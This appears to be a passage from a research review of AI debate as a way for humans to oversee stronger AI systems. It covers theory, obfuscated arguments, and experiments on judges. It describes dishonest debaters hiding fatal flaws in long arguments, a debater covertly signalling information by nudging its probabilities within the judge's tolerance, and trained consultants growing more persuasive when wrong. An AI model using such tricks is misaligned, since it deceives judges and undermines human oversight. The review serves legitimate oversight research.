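They can also save the judge time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted how many bits of a debate she has to read. In their basic method, Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in a long computation, and Bob points to one that is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the disputed result and the two values it came from. If the computation has $s$ operations, that takes at most

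$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits, or about 23 for a million operations. If Bob points to a correct operation, he loses. The researchers proved that a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length can decide everything in PSPACE/poly, a slightly enlarged version of PSPACE. A judge comparing two independent explanations can't skip most of the text in this way, because nobody has shown her where to look.

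All these results assume players who always find the best move, however much computation it takes, and a judge who never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call their own result an analogy and don't expect practical systems to reach all of PSPACE. They also warn that a much stronger debater may be able to tell lies that the other can't refute.

The assumption about the judge is especially generous. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that formal analyses of debate treat human judgements as correct by definition, so no human judgement can count as an error. In their own model, which has one AI system and a fallible human checker, each further check protects against false claims but gives a true claim another chance to fail. If each round has a 95% chance that the system answers adequately and the person checks correctly, a true claim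 is guaranteed only about a 60% chance of surviving ten rounds.

### Arguments too long to check

Real debaters, unlike ones with unlimited abilities, can't always find the flaw in an argument. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano reported on tests of debate with human debaters and judges. They fixed several problems with the rules, but found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the *obfuscated arguments* problem and had no solution to it.

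Refuting a false argument is harder than making one when the honest debater doesn't know where the error is. Suppose the argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false, but if she checks 20 steps at random, she has a 2% chance of finding the error. She can tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. In the debate about primes, Bob could win because he always knew which half of the range Alice had miscounted.

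Short explanations don't avoid the problem, because even one of 200 words can cite a statistical analysis or a long calculation that the judge can't repeat. When the judge compares independent explanations, nobody can ask for the details.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, dealt with part of the difficulty by limiting the work that honesty requires. In *doubly-efficient debate*, the honest side needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Human judgements may be variable, so the protocol treats the outcome of each judgement as random. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, set it out as follows:

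1. Alice works through the computation step by step. At each step she states the probability that the result is 1.
2. Alice and Bob each supply part of a random number, so neither controls it. The result is 1 if the number is no greater than Alice's probability.
3. Bob may accept the step or stop the debate and dispute her probability.
4. If he disputes it, the judge draws many independent samples of that step alone, using human judgements where the step calls for them, and compares their average with Alice's figure.
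5. If he never objects, Alice's final result stands.

The shared random number solves a problem that Irving and colleagues left open. If Alice could choose the random results herself, she could make every step plausible and still reach a very unlikely conclusion.

The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say people would have to examine only a small, fixed number of sentences in a long legal contract. The number is also fixed in the proof for variable judgements, but it isn't small. It depends on a quantity $K$, which measures how much the final result can change when the probabilities of the individual judgements change slightly. With Holland and colleagues' constants, $K = 1$ already requires about 20 million samples of the disputed step. Proofs like this seldom aim for the smallest possible constants, so a practical version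 might need far fewer samples.

The honest side also has to write out all its reasoning in a form people could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this can be impossible. An AI system may reach its answer through a short argument that only another AI can follow, while the version people could follow is too long for any system to produce. Debaters would then have to break the problem into subproblems and explore only one path through them, and hidden flaws would again be a danger.

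*Prover–estimator debate*, a 2025 follow-up to doubly-efficient debate, is meant for this case. The prover divides a claim into smaller claims. The estimator gives each one a probability of being true, and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then says whether an estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim until it reaches something a person can judge.

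Suppose the estimator suspects a flaw somewhere in the 1,000 steps and gives each step a 99% chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all are right is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000, so the argument fails. If the prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, she can't easily show that any particular estimate is wrong.

An honest argument of 1,000 steps would also fail under the same estimates. The prover would have to show that each step deserves a probability of nearly 100% instead of 99%, and such a small difference is hard to demonstrate. The protocol therefore guarantees success for the honest side only when the argument is *stable*, meaning that its conclusion doesn't depend on such small differences. Some true claims may have no stable argument, and the protocol doesn't guarantee that a debater can establish them.

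### What an honest debater can still choose

Even when the right side wins with true statements, it usually has many to choose from. Holland and colleagues studied how a debater can use this freedom. For example, a fact-checker explaining why masks ran short could reach the correct verdict using only accurate facts, but choose the ones that embarrass a particular politician. The reader would be right about the claim but might have a distorted view of the politician.

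Their mathematical example uses doubly-efficient debate. The judge tolerates small errors in Alice's probabilities, up to about one part in 600 when $K = 1$. Alice can therefore raise or lower each figure slightly to signal one thing or another, without losing the debate. Each change reveals very little, but the total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

Holland and colleagues propose that the judge also check for errors that persist in the same direction over several rounds. This limits the trick they studied but gives the judge more work. It doesn't ensure that an honest debater's choice of facts is fair. The result is about the information a debate carries, and they didn't test whether it would change anyone's beliefs.

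In a debate with replies, an opponent can object to a one-sided selection of facts, but this helps the opponent only if the objection affects the verdict. When the explanations are written independently, neither writer has seen the other's selection, so the judge has to notice that it is one-sided without their help.

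## Do people judge better when shown an explanation for each answer?

Untrained language models mostly judged worse when they decided from two explanations. People might do better because they have common sense and can notice when an explanation is incoherent. In several experiments, researchers gave people written explanations for both answers and counted how often they chose the right answer. The second explanation usually kept readers from being misled by a wrong first one, but it also made them doubt explanations that were right, and their overall accuracy rarely improved.

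### One explanation or two

Si and colleagues ran the most direct test. They recruited 80 people online and split them into five groups of 16. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true. The claims came from a collection whose contributors used Wikipedia to write statements meant to fool other people. The researchers kept only claims that take at least two sentences of Wikipedia to check.

One group saw only the claims. Along with the claims, a second group saw ten Wikipedia passages, a third saw ChatGPT's verdict and explanation, a fourth saw both the passages and that explanation, and a fifth saw two explanations, one arguing for "true" and the other for "false".

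People who read a single explanation were right 74% of the time, compared with 73% for those who read the passages and 59% for those who saw only the claims. They also took about one minute per claim, compared with two and a half for those who read the passages. But these averages combine claims that ChatGPT judged correctly with claims it got wrong, and the explanations look less helpful when the two groups are separated.

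| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right (%) | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61 | 49 |
| Ten passages | 79 | 54 |
| One explanation | 87 | 35 |
| Ten passages and one explanation | 87 | 43 |
| An explanation for each answer | 73 | 56 |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation judged less accurately than they would have with no help or by guessing at random. Following a system's advice even when it is wrong is called *over-reliance*. Many of these readers wrote that they trusted ChatGPT because its explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or because they knew nothing about the subject.

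Adding a second explanation raised accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims that ChatGPT had misjudged, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on claims that ChatGPT had judged correctly. Both changes are too large to be chance. ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims, so the loss affected far more claims than the gain. Weighted by these shares, overall accuracy with both explanations was about 69%. People who read both explanations did no better than people who read the passages. They scored lower when ChatGPT was right, and their two-point lead when it was wrong could easily be chance.

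Readers of a single explanation also learned ChatGPT's verdict, while readers of both explanations did not. A reader who didn't know whether a claim was true could copy the verdict if she had one explanation, but had to choose an answer herself if she had two. The missing verdict may therefore account for part of the change in both columns between one explanation and two.

### How readers chose between the two

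Readers who saw both explanations most often said they decided by comparing how strong the two were (41.8% of cases). One found the refutation more logical, and another thought the supporting explanation was "trying too hard". Some readers caught factual errors or bad reasoning in the explanation for the wrong answer.

In another 26.9% of cases, both explanations led to the same answer, and readers adopted it. One false claim was that the only verified original sled from the film *Citizen Kane* had sold for more than a hundred thousand dollars. In the supporting explanation, ChatGPT wrote that the claim was true, but both explanations mentioned more than one sled, so a reader rejected the claim. Sometimes ChatGPT did not follow its instructions and wrote that a claim was true when the researchers had asked it to explain why the claim was false.

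These readers had little to compare, because ChatGPT had failed to make a case for one side. That failure is a useful clue, but readers wouldn't get it from a model that always defends its assigned answer competently. The 56% and 73% may therefore overstate how well people would judge if the model argued better.

Readers can catch some errors without seeing a second explanation. For example, ChatGPT labeled as false the true claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but its explanation gave those same two places. Among readers who correctly overruled a single explanation, the most common reason, at 40.7%, was noticing that it contradicted itself.

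### When would the second explanation be worth it?

The results of Si and colleagues allow a simple calculation. Let $p$ be the share of claims on which the single explanation is right. If the four accuracies stay fixed, readers of one explanation are right with probability

$$A_{\text{one}} = 0.87p + 0.35(1-p),$$

and readers of both with probability

$$A_{\text{both}} = 0.73p + 0.56(1-p).$$

The difference is

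$$A_{\text{both}} - A_{\text{one}} = 0.21(1-p) - 0.14p = 0.21 - 0.35p,$$

which is zero when $p = 0.6$. Showing both explanations raises accuracy only if the single explanation is right less than 60% of the time. At the 78% in this experiment, it costs about six points. With a program that was right only half the time, it would gain three or four.

By the same arithmetic, the passages beat a single explanation whenever the program is right less than about 70% of the time. They also beat a pair of explanations unless the program is right less than 25% of the time, in which case readers would do better to believe the opposite of its verdicts. The passages take longer to read, though, and a reader who copied every ChatGPT verdict would have scored 78%, at least as well as any of the five groups.

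The 60% is only an illustration, because the four accuracies would change if the program did. People who knew the program was wrong half the time would trust its explanations less, so fewer would believe the wrong ones. A better program would make fewer mistakes, but those would probably be on harder claims and come with more convincing explanations. It would also argue better for the wrong side, which could lower the accuracy of people who read both sides.

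The groups were also small, with 16 people in each. The standard error is about 8 points for the 21-point gain and about 5 points for the 14-point loss. Shifting each by one standard error can move the break-even point anywhere from about 40% to 76%.

Finally, the calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. Someone checking a medical claim might think it much worse to believe a wrong explanation than to doubt a right one. If the first mistake were more than about 2.4 times as bad as the second, showing both explanations would have been better even at 78%.

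### Arguments from paid advocates

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid people to persuade judges in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, whereas ChatGPT was not rewarded for persuading anyone in the tests above. Fourteen experienced writers read stories of about 5,000 words, mostly science fiction, and argued for one of two answers to each question about them. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three short quotations. Writers earned 10 cents each time a judge chose a correct answer they had defended and 50 cents for an incorrect one, because incorrect answers are harder to defend.

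The researchers then gave 194 other people 90 seconds to answer each question. They could always search the story. For some questions they also saw the quotations for both answers, and for others they saw both the quotations and the arguments. Each person worked under all three conditions but never saw the same question twice.

On about half of the questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with only the story, 73.3% with the story and quotations, and 71.7% with the story, quotations and arguments. The order was the same on the remaining questions, so the quotations helped, but adding the arguments did not.

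Parrish and colleagues considered several possible reasons for this result. In a follow-up survey of 91 judges, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, some because they had found too many misleading. But these judges were no less accurate than those who used the arguments. The time limit didn't seem to matter much either, since accuracy in a pilot was nearly the same with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds.

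Some judges may have been swayed by irrelevant features such as length. Every ten extra words in an argument raised its chance of winning by about 1.2 percentage points, although arguments for correct answers were no longer than those for incorrect ones. The researchers also suspected that the arguments failed to help judges because neither responded to the other.

### Adding a reply

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested that suspicion. Ten writers added replies attacking the existing arguments. Reviewers checked a sample and found that 90% of the replies for correct answers and 85% of those for incorrect answers clearly addressed the opposing argument.

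The judges were the better-performing half of the 32 people in a pilot. They had up to five minutes with the story for each judgement, and answered once after the opening arguments and again after the replies. They could decline to answer. At first, the payments made declining worthwhile for anyone less than 60% sure. The researchers later raised this threshold to 75% because judges had been too confident.

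The table shows the judges' final answers. Judges in the "quotations only" rows never saw any arguments.

| Condition | Correct (%) | Incorrect (%) | No answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% threshold, quotations only | 74.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 |
| 60% threshold, arguments and replies | 72.2 | 20.7 | 7.1 |
| 75% threshold, quotations only | 66.7 | 13.7 | 19.6 |
| 75% threshold, arguments and replies | 64.7 | 13.3 | 22.0 |

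The arguments made no statistically significant difference under either threshold, and the replies didn't help. At the lower threshold, judges were right 72.8% of the time before reading the replies and 72.2% afterwards. At the higher threshold, accuracy rose from 60.6% to 64.7%, but it rose almost as much among judges who saw no arguments and just spent longer on the question.

Parrish and colleagues blame part of this on the questions. Some had a plainly correct answer, which its defender could support with facts from the story. Others asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and both answers were somewhat defensible. The wrong answers also had capable defenders. Reviewers rated how close each opening argument came to the best possible case for its side, on a scale from 1 to 10. Arguments for correct answers averaged 7.5, and arguments for incorrect ones averaged 7.2. Because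 of what reviewers were rating, the small gap isn't a direct measure of the truth advantage, but the scores do rule out poor writing as the explanation.

Neither experiment included judges who saw an argument for only one answer, so neither tests whether a second argument prevents over-reliance. In both, judges did no better with two arguments than with none. Hirt and Markman's baseball experiment had a similar result.

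The judges also had no prior beliefs about the stories, unlike the people in live debates by Carro and colleagues, who already had a view on the answer.

### Advice from a model that is usually right

In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people questioned a model freely, which is closer to how people use a chatbot. Half of them read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it. Each of the 192 participants answered four questions, and the model's own answer was right on three of them. Participants first guessed without the model's help, and 55% of these guesses were correct. They could later ask the model for its own answer, unlike the people who read both explanations in Si and colleagues' experiment.

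Participants who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who did not, but the difference was not statistically significant. The model they consulted scored 75% on its own. Participants who read the arguments were about as accurate as the model, while those who did not were measurably less accurate.

An average participant who started at even odds would have ended up about 74% confident in the model's answer after reading the arguments, and about 83% confident without reading them. The arguments helped on the questions the model got wrong, and the researchers found no comparable loss on the questions it got right.

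That is a better result than Si and colleagues found, but it comes from an analysis that Recchia and colleagues had not planned. Each person faced only one question on which the model was wrong, and the two groups together answered just 72 of these 192 questions correctly. In 20 of those 72 conversations, the model had switched to arguing for the right answer. In another 40, people had noticed the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from what it told them, or both.

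The extra caution worsened participants' *Brier scores*, which Recchia and colleagues calculated from the squared gap between the probabilities people gave and the correct answers. Lower scores are better. Participants who read both arguments scored 0.376, and the others scored 0.329. The researchers explain that both groups were about equally accurate, but the group without arguments was more confident in a model that was right three times out of four. The score penalises too little confidence as well as too much, so someone who puts 60% on answers that are right three-quarters of the time gets a worse score than someone who puts 80% on them. With a less reliable model, the ranking could have been reversed.

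More time and outside sources did not solve the problem either. In a second study, 106 people spent about 20 minutes researching each question online after reading an answer from GPT-4. Half also received questions that GPT-4 suggested they look into. People who received these suggestions were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't and 75% for GPT-4's answers.

### The same trade with a newer model

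*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested explanations of answers by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model released in 2025. The participants were high-school graduates in five groups of 25. Each participant saw eight hard problems in mathematics, physics or chemistry and judged whether the model's answer to each was correct. The researchers chose the problems so that half of the answers were wrong.

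All the groups saw the model's answer, and only the explanation differed. This avoids the complication in the experiment by Si and colleagues, where people who read both explanations didn't know ChatGPT's verdict.

People who saw only an argument for the model's answer accepted 74.0% of the correct answers and 58.0% of the wrong ones. People who saw arguments for and against it accepted 67.7% of the correct answers and 46.9% of the wrong ones. So even when people could see the model's answer, adding arguments against it still reduced over-reliance, but it also still made them reject more correct answers.

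Palod and colleagues conclude that the two-sided explanation was the only kind that helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures support this only modestly. Overall accuracy was 60.4% with two-sided explanations and 58.3% with one-sided ones, a difference of about four judgements out of 200. People who read the model's raw reasoning also scored 60.4%, though they accepted more right answers and more wrong ones. With no explanation, accuracy was 53.8%.

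The result also depends on the choice to make half of the answers wrong. By the earlier calculation, these figures mean that showing both sides lowers people's accuracy once the model is right more than about 64% of the time, close to the 60% from Si and colleagues. At 78%, it would have lowered accuracy by two or three percentage points.

In both experiments, readers may have become slightly better at telling good answers from bad when they saw two explanations instead of one, though the comparison is rough. With one explanation, Si and colleagues' readers agreed with ChatGPT's verdict 22 percentage points more often when it was right than when it was wrong. With two, the gap was 29 points. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, it grew from 16 points to 21. But Si and colleagues' readers also became more suspicious overall. ChatGPT was right on 78% of claims, and they went from agreeing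 with it slightly too often, on about 82% of claims, to agreeing too seldom, on 67%.

Readers' opinions are a poor guide to which format is better. Palod and colleagues' participants found the one-sided explanation helpful in 83.0% of cases and the two-sided one in 72.4%, although the one-sided explanation led them to accept more wrong answers. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations made people follow an AI system's predictions more often but did not make their decisions more accurate. Their reliance on wrong predictions grew at least as much as their reliance on right ones.

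### Evidence without a conclusion

*Show me the evidence* (2026) describes two main approaches to reducing over-reliance. One gets people to consider the evidence for themselves, and the other helps them understand how reliable the system is. Competing explanations are one way to do the first, but a simpler way has worked better.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of help for people fact-checking sentences written by Google's Gemini. The study's fact-checking program searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they showed and gave a verdict. The study focused on the 280 sentences about which the program was least confident, and the program was right on only 60.5% of them.

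For the two-sided version, participants saw two complete write-ups, one ending in "accurate" and one in "inaccurate". The researchers had run the program 50 times on each sentence and picked the best write-up for each verdict. Unlike in the usual method, they did not tell the program to defend a side.

| Help | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 67.3 |
| Write-ups for both verdicts | 64.9 |
| One complete write-up | 69.8 |
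| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3 |

Only the search results and quotations improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount. People relied too much on a single write-up when it was wrong. With two write-ups, they no longer did this, but they did no better than without help even when the program was right. Jain and colleagues suspect that many people ignored the write-ups, which together were twice as long as any other form of help. They hadn't trained the program to argue for both sides, and they think the method could be much better.

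The calculation from Si and colleagues' figures predicts that people will do equally well with one explanation or two when the program is right about 60% of the time. Here they scored about five points lower with two, which is another reason not to treat 60% as a general break-even point.

The quotations avoided the trade-off between trusting the program too much and trusting it too little. When the program's verdict was right, they raised readers' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, they did not lower accuracy, which was 64.0% with the quotations and 61.5% without help. The program can reach a wrong verdict from useful evidence, and a reader who sees only the evidence may still draw the right conclusion.

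*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports a similar contrast in a test where people checked AI-generated answers against a document. Those who saw relevant passages worked faster than those who had the full document, and did about as well. Those who saw explanations from a language model were also fast, but they trusted the explanations too much and became less accurate.

The advantage of evidence may disappear with practice. When Jain and colleagues repeated their test with participants who had more practice, accuracy without help on the difficult sentences rose to 74.1%, and the quotations no longer made a measurable difference. A complete write-up that included the program's confidence lowered accuracy to 70.0%.

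These results suggest that designers of fact-checkers could try a version of the method in which each side supplies its best evidence but no argument. In Parrish and colleagues' first experiment, advocates for the two answers chose quotations from the story, and these raised judges' accuracy by four to ten points over the story alone. But the judges had only 90 seconds to search a long story, so any relevant quotations might have helped. To find out whether it matters that the evidence comes from opposing sides, researchers would need to compare these quotations with ones picked by a neutral reader.

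## How much of debate's benefit comes from seeing both sides?

Unlike a single consultant, a debate shows the judge both sides' cases, lets the judge compare them directly, and includes replies. Trained debaters have also practiced against an opponent. Arnesen and colleagues measured the effect of each of these differences separately in their 2024 experiments. They found that most of the gain came from seeing both sides, and they found no sign that the replies helped.

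### A story the judge can't read

Like Parrish and colleagues, Arnesen and colleagues took their questions from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long stories. They used only hard questions, which most people had got wrong after 45 seconds with the story. They kept two of the four options, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one.

Unlike Parrish and colleagues' judges, this judge could not search the story. It received only the speeches and the passages quoted in them, and a program marked each quotation that matched the story exactly. This arrangement, in which the arguers can read a source that the judge can't, is called a *hidden-text setting*. It lets researchers study a judge that has less information than the debaters, even when the debaters are weaker models than the judge. Here the debaters were versions of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, and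 the judge was GPT-4 Turbo.

Arnesen and colleagues first had to train their judge, GPT-4 Turbo, because it sided with consultants too often and was overconfident when it stated probabilities. They used 1,611 transcripts of earlier debates and consultancies, along with the verdicts and confidence levels of their human judges. About a tenth of those verdicts may have been wrong, but training still made the model more accurate, and its confidence matched its accuracy better. They then tested it on 433 questions.

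### From 68% to 77%

The table shows the judge's accuracy, averaged over versions of the debaters and consultants from different points in training. The "easier" questions are the 66% on which the debater model chose to defend the correct answer before it had practised debating against itself.

| Protocol | All questions (%) | Easier (%) | Harder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68 | 73.5 | 56.7 |
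| Ensembled consultancy | 72 | 79.2 | 59.3 |
| Double consultancy | 75 | 82.2 | 62.0 |
| Debate | 77 | 82.5 | 65.7 |

In ensembled consultancy, the judge still reads one case at a time, so the first four points come from also scoring the case for the other answer. If the right answer has strong evidence and the wrong one has little, the two scores will differ even when the judge is unsure about each.

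Double consultancy uses the same consultants but shows the judge both cases together, which added three points. Averaging separate scores already cancels a judge's leniency, so leniency can't explain this gain. The judge presumably also learned something from comparing the cases, for example when a quotation in one undermined a claim in the other.

The last two points could come from the replies or from the training, because the debaters were trained against an opponent and the consultants were not. Two points is also only about nine of the 433 questions.

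To separate the effect of replies from the effect of practice against an opponent, Arnesen and colleagues trained another set of models to give just one speech each. The judge was as accurate on these one-turn debates as on the two-turn ones, even though the debaters couldn't reply to each other. In the one-turn format, the judge reads one speech for each side in both debate and double consultancy, and early in training its accuracy was the same for both. In the second half of training, it was more accurate with every version of the debaters than with any version of the consultants. The difference was statistically significant for all but the last version of the consultants. Practice against an opponent can therefore explain debate's remaining lead even if replies contribute nothing.

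So about seven of the nine points between single consultancy and debate came from seeing both sides, and the other two probably came from training. On the harder questions, debate beat double consultancy by 3.7 points, which was about two-fifths of its gain over single consultancy. On the easier ones, it beat double consultancy by 0.3 points. Replies could matter more when the right answer is harder to find. But there were only about 150 harder questions, and the training could explain this difference too.

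The total gain depends on the baseline. Single consultancy is a weak baseline partly because the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. Recchia and colleagues point out that double consultancy resembles their experiment, where reading both arguments helped people little. In that experiment, however, the model was usually right.

The debater model's own choice is a more demanding baseline. Always accepting the answer it wanted to defend would have been right 66% of the time. The judge, which couldn't see the story, was right 75% of the time after reading the consultant counterpart's arguments for both answers. Freedman and colleagues got much worse results with ArgLLMs, where scoring a model's arguments usually did worse than asking the model directly. However, the judge here was a larger model than the one that wrote the arguments, and it had been trained for the task.

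### What the models learned from winning

The debaters first learned to imitate transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4. They then practised against copies of themselves. At each turn, the model being trained wrote two versions of its speech, and the debate continued separately from each one. At the end, the judge stated its confidence in that model's side. Training then pushed the model towards the version that had led to higher confidence. If the two versions led to confidences of $c_1$ and $c_2$, the target probability of preferring the first was

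$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-7(c_1-c_2)}}.$$

For example, confidences of 70% and 60% give a target of about 67%. The procedure never uses the correct answer, so it can reward the truth only through the judge.

The fully trained debater beat its starting version in 82.5% of debates. When copies of the trained model debated each other, the judge was four points more accurate than when copies of the starting version did. Arnesen and colleagues report that an earlier attempt to train debaters on the same kind of task, described in Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, did not significantly improve accuracy.

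The consultants also became more persuasive. The judge sided with them 36% of the time at first and about 50% by the end. The judge's accuracy did not improve, so the consultants had evidently become more convincing when they were wrong as well as when they were right.

Training also changed how the models argued. The trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than their starting version did. The trained consultants quoted 70% fewer, although this figure varied so much that it was barely statistically significant. In the trained consultant's second speech, 98% of the quoted material had already appeared in its first.

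Arnesen and colleagues suggest that having an opponent makes low-effort tactics less effective. Repeating a claim or asserting it without evidence may impress a judge who hears only one side, but it looks weak next to a speech with good quotations. A tactic that works equally well for both answers also gives neither debater an advantage.

To check whether the models had merely learned the quirks of one judge, the researchers had GPT-4o, which they hadn't trained as a judge, decide the same contests. Win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants, so the debaters' persuasiveness carried over to the second judge much better. Because both judges came from OpenAI, they may share some weaknesses.

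This suggests that a writer of explanations could benefit from practising against an opposing writer, even if the two never reply to each other during actual fact-checking.

### The first hidden-text debates

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced this version of the task with people in every role. Most of the 19 participants came from New York University's debate team. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, but each extra round slightly reduced her score.

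Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0. The difference in accuracy was only just significant, and conditions weren't fully equal because the consultancies began months after the debates and involved a somewhat different group of people.

The consultants quoted more of the story per round than the two debaters did together, but their quotations were less useful because one person chose them all. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge failed to get the key evidence from a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. In a debate, an opponent has a reason to quote that evidence in an opening speech, before any rebuttals.

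The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 did the arguing. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. As a consultant, GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were more accurate when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). This makes consultancy look safer than it would be with a more deceptive consultant.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters. In each three-round debate, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 drafts of every speech, and the same model, standing in for the judge, picked the most persuasive.

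| Judge | No help (%) | Consultancy (%) | Debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48 | 54 | 76 |

The 22-point gap for the AI judge exaggerates what debate adds. As a co-author of the later experiments explains in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, this judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Let $a_c$ be the share of correct consultants it agrees with and $a_w$ the share of wrong ones. Since half the consultants are wrong, its accuracy is

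$$\frac{a_c + (1-a_w)}{2}.$$

If the average of $a_c$ and $a_w$ is 0.9, then $a_w$ is at least 0.8, because $a_c$ can't exceed 1. Accuracy is therefore at most 60%, however good the arguments are. Hearing a case for the other answer is enough to remove this limit. For less credulous judges, debate's lead over consultancy was similar in all three experiments, at ten points for both groups of people and nine for Arnesen and colleagues' trained judge.

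Khan and colleagues also compared 20 debaters of different strengths. The more persuasive a debater was overall, the larger its advantage when it defended the correct answer, so optimising for persuasion increased the truth advantage. With consultants, optimising for persuasion reduced the truth advantage because it helped the wrong answers more, and the judge became less accurate.

### Were the replies poor, or did they not matter?

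To explain their result, Arnesen and colleagues suggest that the debaters may have failed to refute each other properly or that the judge may not benefit from refutations.

Their transcripts support the first reading. A judge could learn little from one exchange in the debate about the family travelling between planets. One trained debater starts a quotation in its reply and gets stuck, repeating "It's not big, but" dozens of times. Its opponent cites a complaint about the family's vehicle as evidence that they are travelling to make money, on the grounds that buying the vehicle was a commercial transaction.

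GPT-4 wasn't good at replying in 2023 either. Michael and colleagues had judges rate how well debaters engaged with each other's arguments on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-4 averaged 1.6 and the human debaters 2.5. More than a third of the material GPT-4 quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for the human debaters.

Some evidence suggests that good replies would have helped human judges. Michael and colleagues looked for the reasons why judges of human debates chose the wrong answer. In a quarter of these cases the judge had stopped after one round, and in about a fifth the debater defending the right answer hadn't responded to the other side. But this amounts to about two dozen debates, and the researchers looked for reasons only where the verdict was wrong, so judges who stopped early may have been right most of the time. In a survey by Khan and colleagues, none of the 16 judges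 who answered said they usually decided after the first round, and 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful.

Replies seem less useful when measured by judges' accuracy. Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds between GPT-4 Turbo debaters, which argued far better than the small Llama models. AI judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and GPT-3.5, the weakest judge, became much less accurate after the second. The replies that people wrote for Parrish and colleagues didn't help judges either, though they were mostly relevant.

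Later work with newer models has mostly had similar results. Elasky and colleagues found in 2026 that removing the rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged in the model pairings where debate helped. But their critic reads the proposed answer before objecting to it, so even the shortened debate includes one reply. Their result shows that a longer exchange adds little, but doesn't show that a judge could do without that first reply.

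The exception comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). In its training experiments, a rebuttal turn helped a judge that the researchers had deliberately weakened so it could barely reason, but didn't help their standard judge.

Poor replies are therefore a good explanation for the Llama results, but not for all the later ones. A more likely general explanation is that a capable judge who has read both cases can already see most of what a reply would point out. If so, replies should help more when the judge is weak or the flaw is well hidden. The larger gap on Arnesen and colleagues' harder questions is only loosely consistent with this. A direct test would need strong debaters, questions on which the judge often misses the flaw, and the same opening speeches with and without replies.

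### Why quotations count for so much

Replies may also add little in the hidden-text setting. Suppose one debater quotes a character and the other answers that the quotation is out of context. The judge can't check the story, so she can't tell who is right unless the second debater quotes a passage that settles the matter. A debater who knows of such a passage can often quote it in the opening speech instead.

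Some good objections can't be made by quoting the story. In the debate about the family, both sides say the story never mentions the motive their opponent describes. Such an objection can be decisive for anyone who has read the story, but this judge has no way to confirm it.

To test how much the judge relied on quotations and on arguments, Khan and colleagues compared debates containing only quotations, only arguments, or both. GPT-4 Turbo was most accurate as a judge when it saw only quotations and least accurate when it saw only arguments. Adding arguments to the quotations made it less accurate because the arguments helped the side defending the wrong answer. The researchers still used both in their main experiments because people find that format more natural to read. In their survey of human judges, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations.

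The mistakes show the same pattern. When human judges got a debate wrong, Khan and colleagues blamed the correct side's poor choice of quotations in 67% of cases and a failure to answer the opponent in 26%. Often the debater hadn't used a passage in the story that would have proved the right answer or refuted the wrong one. In 26% of cases, overlapping with those above, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations at all.

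Success in this setting therefore depends heavily on finding the right passage. Two debaters with opposite goals are good at finding it because each searches for what the other would leave out. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage, which suggests that some of the gain comes from retrieving evidence rather than from checking arguments better. Arnesen and colleagues warn that a gap in access to a text may not represent a gap in reasoning ability well.

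Khan and colleagues chose the hidden-text task partly because debate hadn't helped in their earlier tests, where the judge had the same information as the debaters. They also found that models often conceded when asked to defend a wrong answer to a mathematics or general-knowledge question. A wrong answer about a long story is easier to defend, because some passage usually seems to support it. This made the experiments workable, but it also favoured questions where selective quotation can make both answers look plausible.

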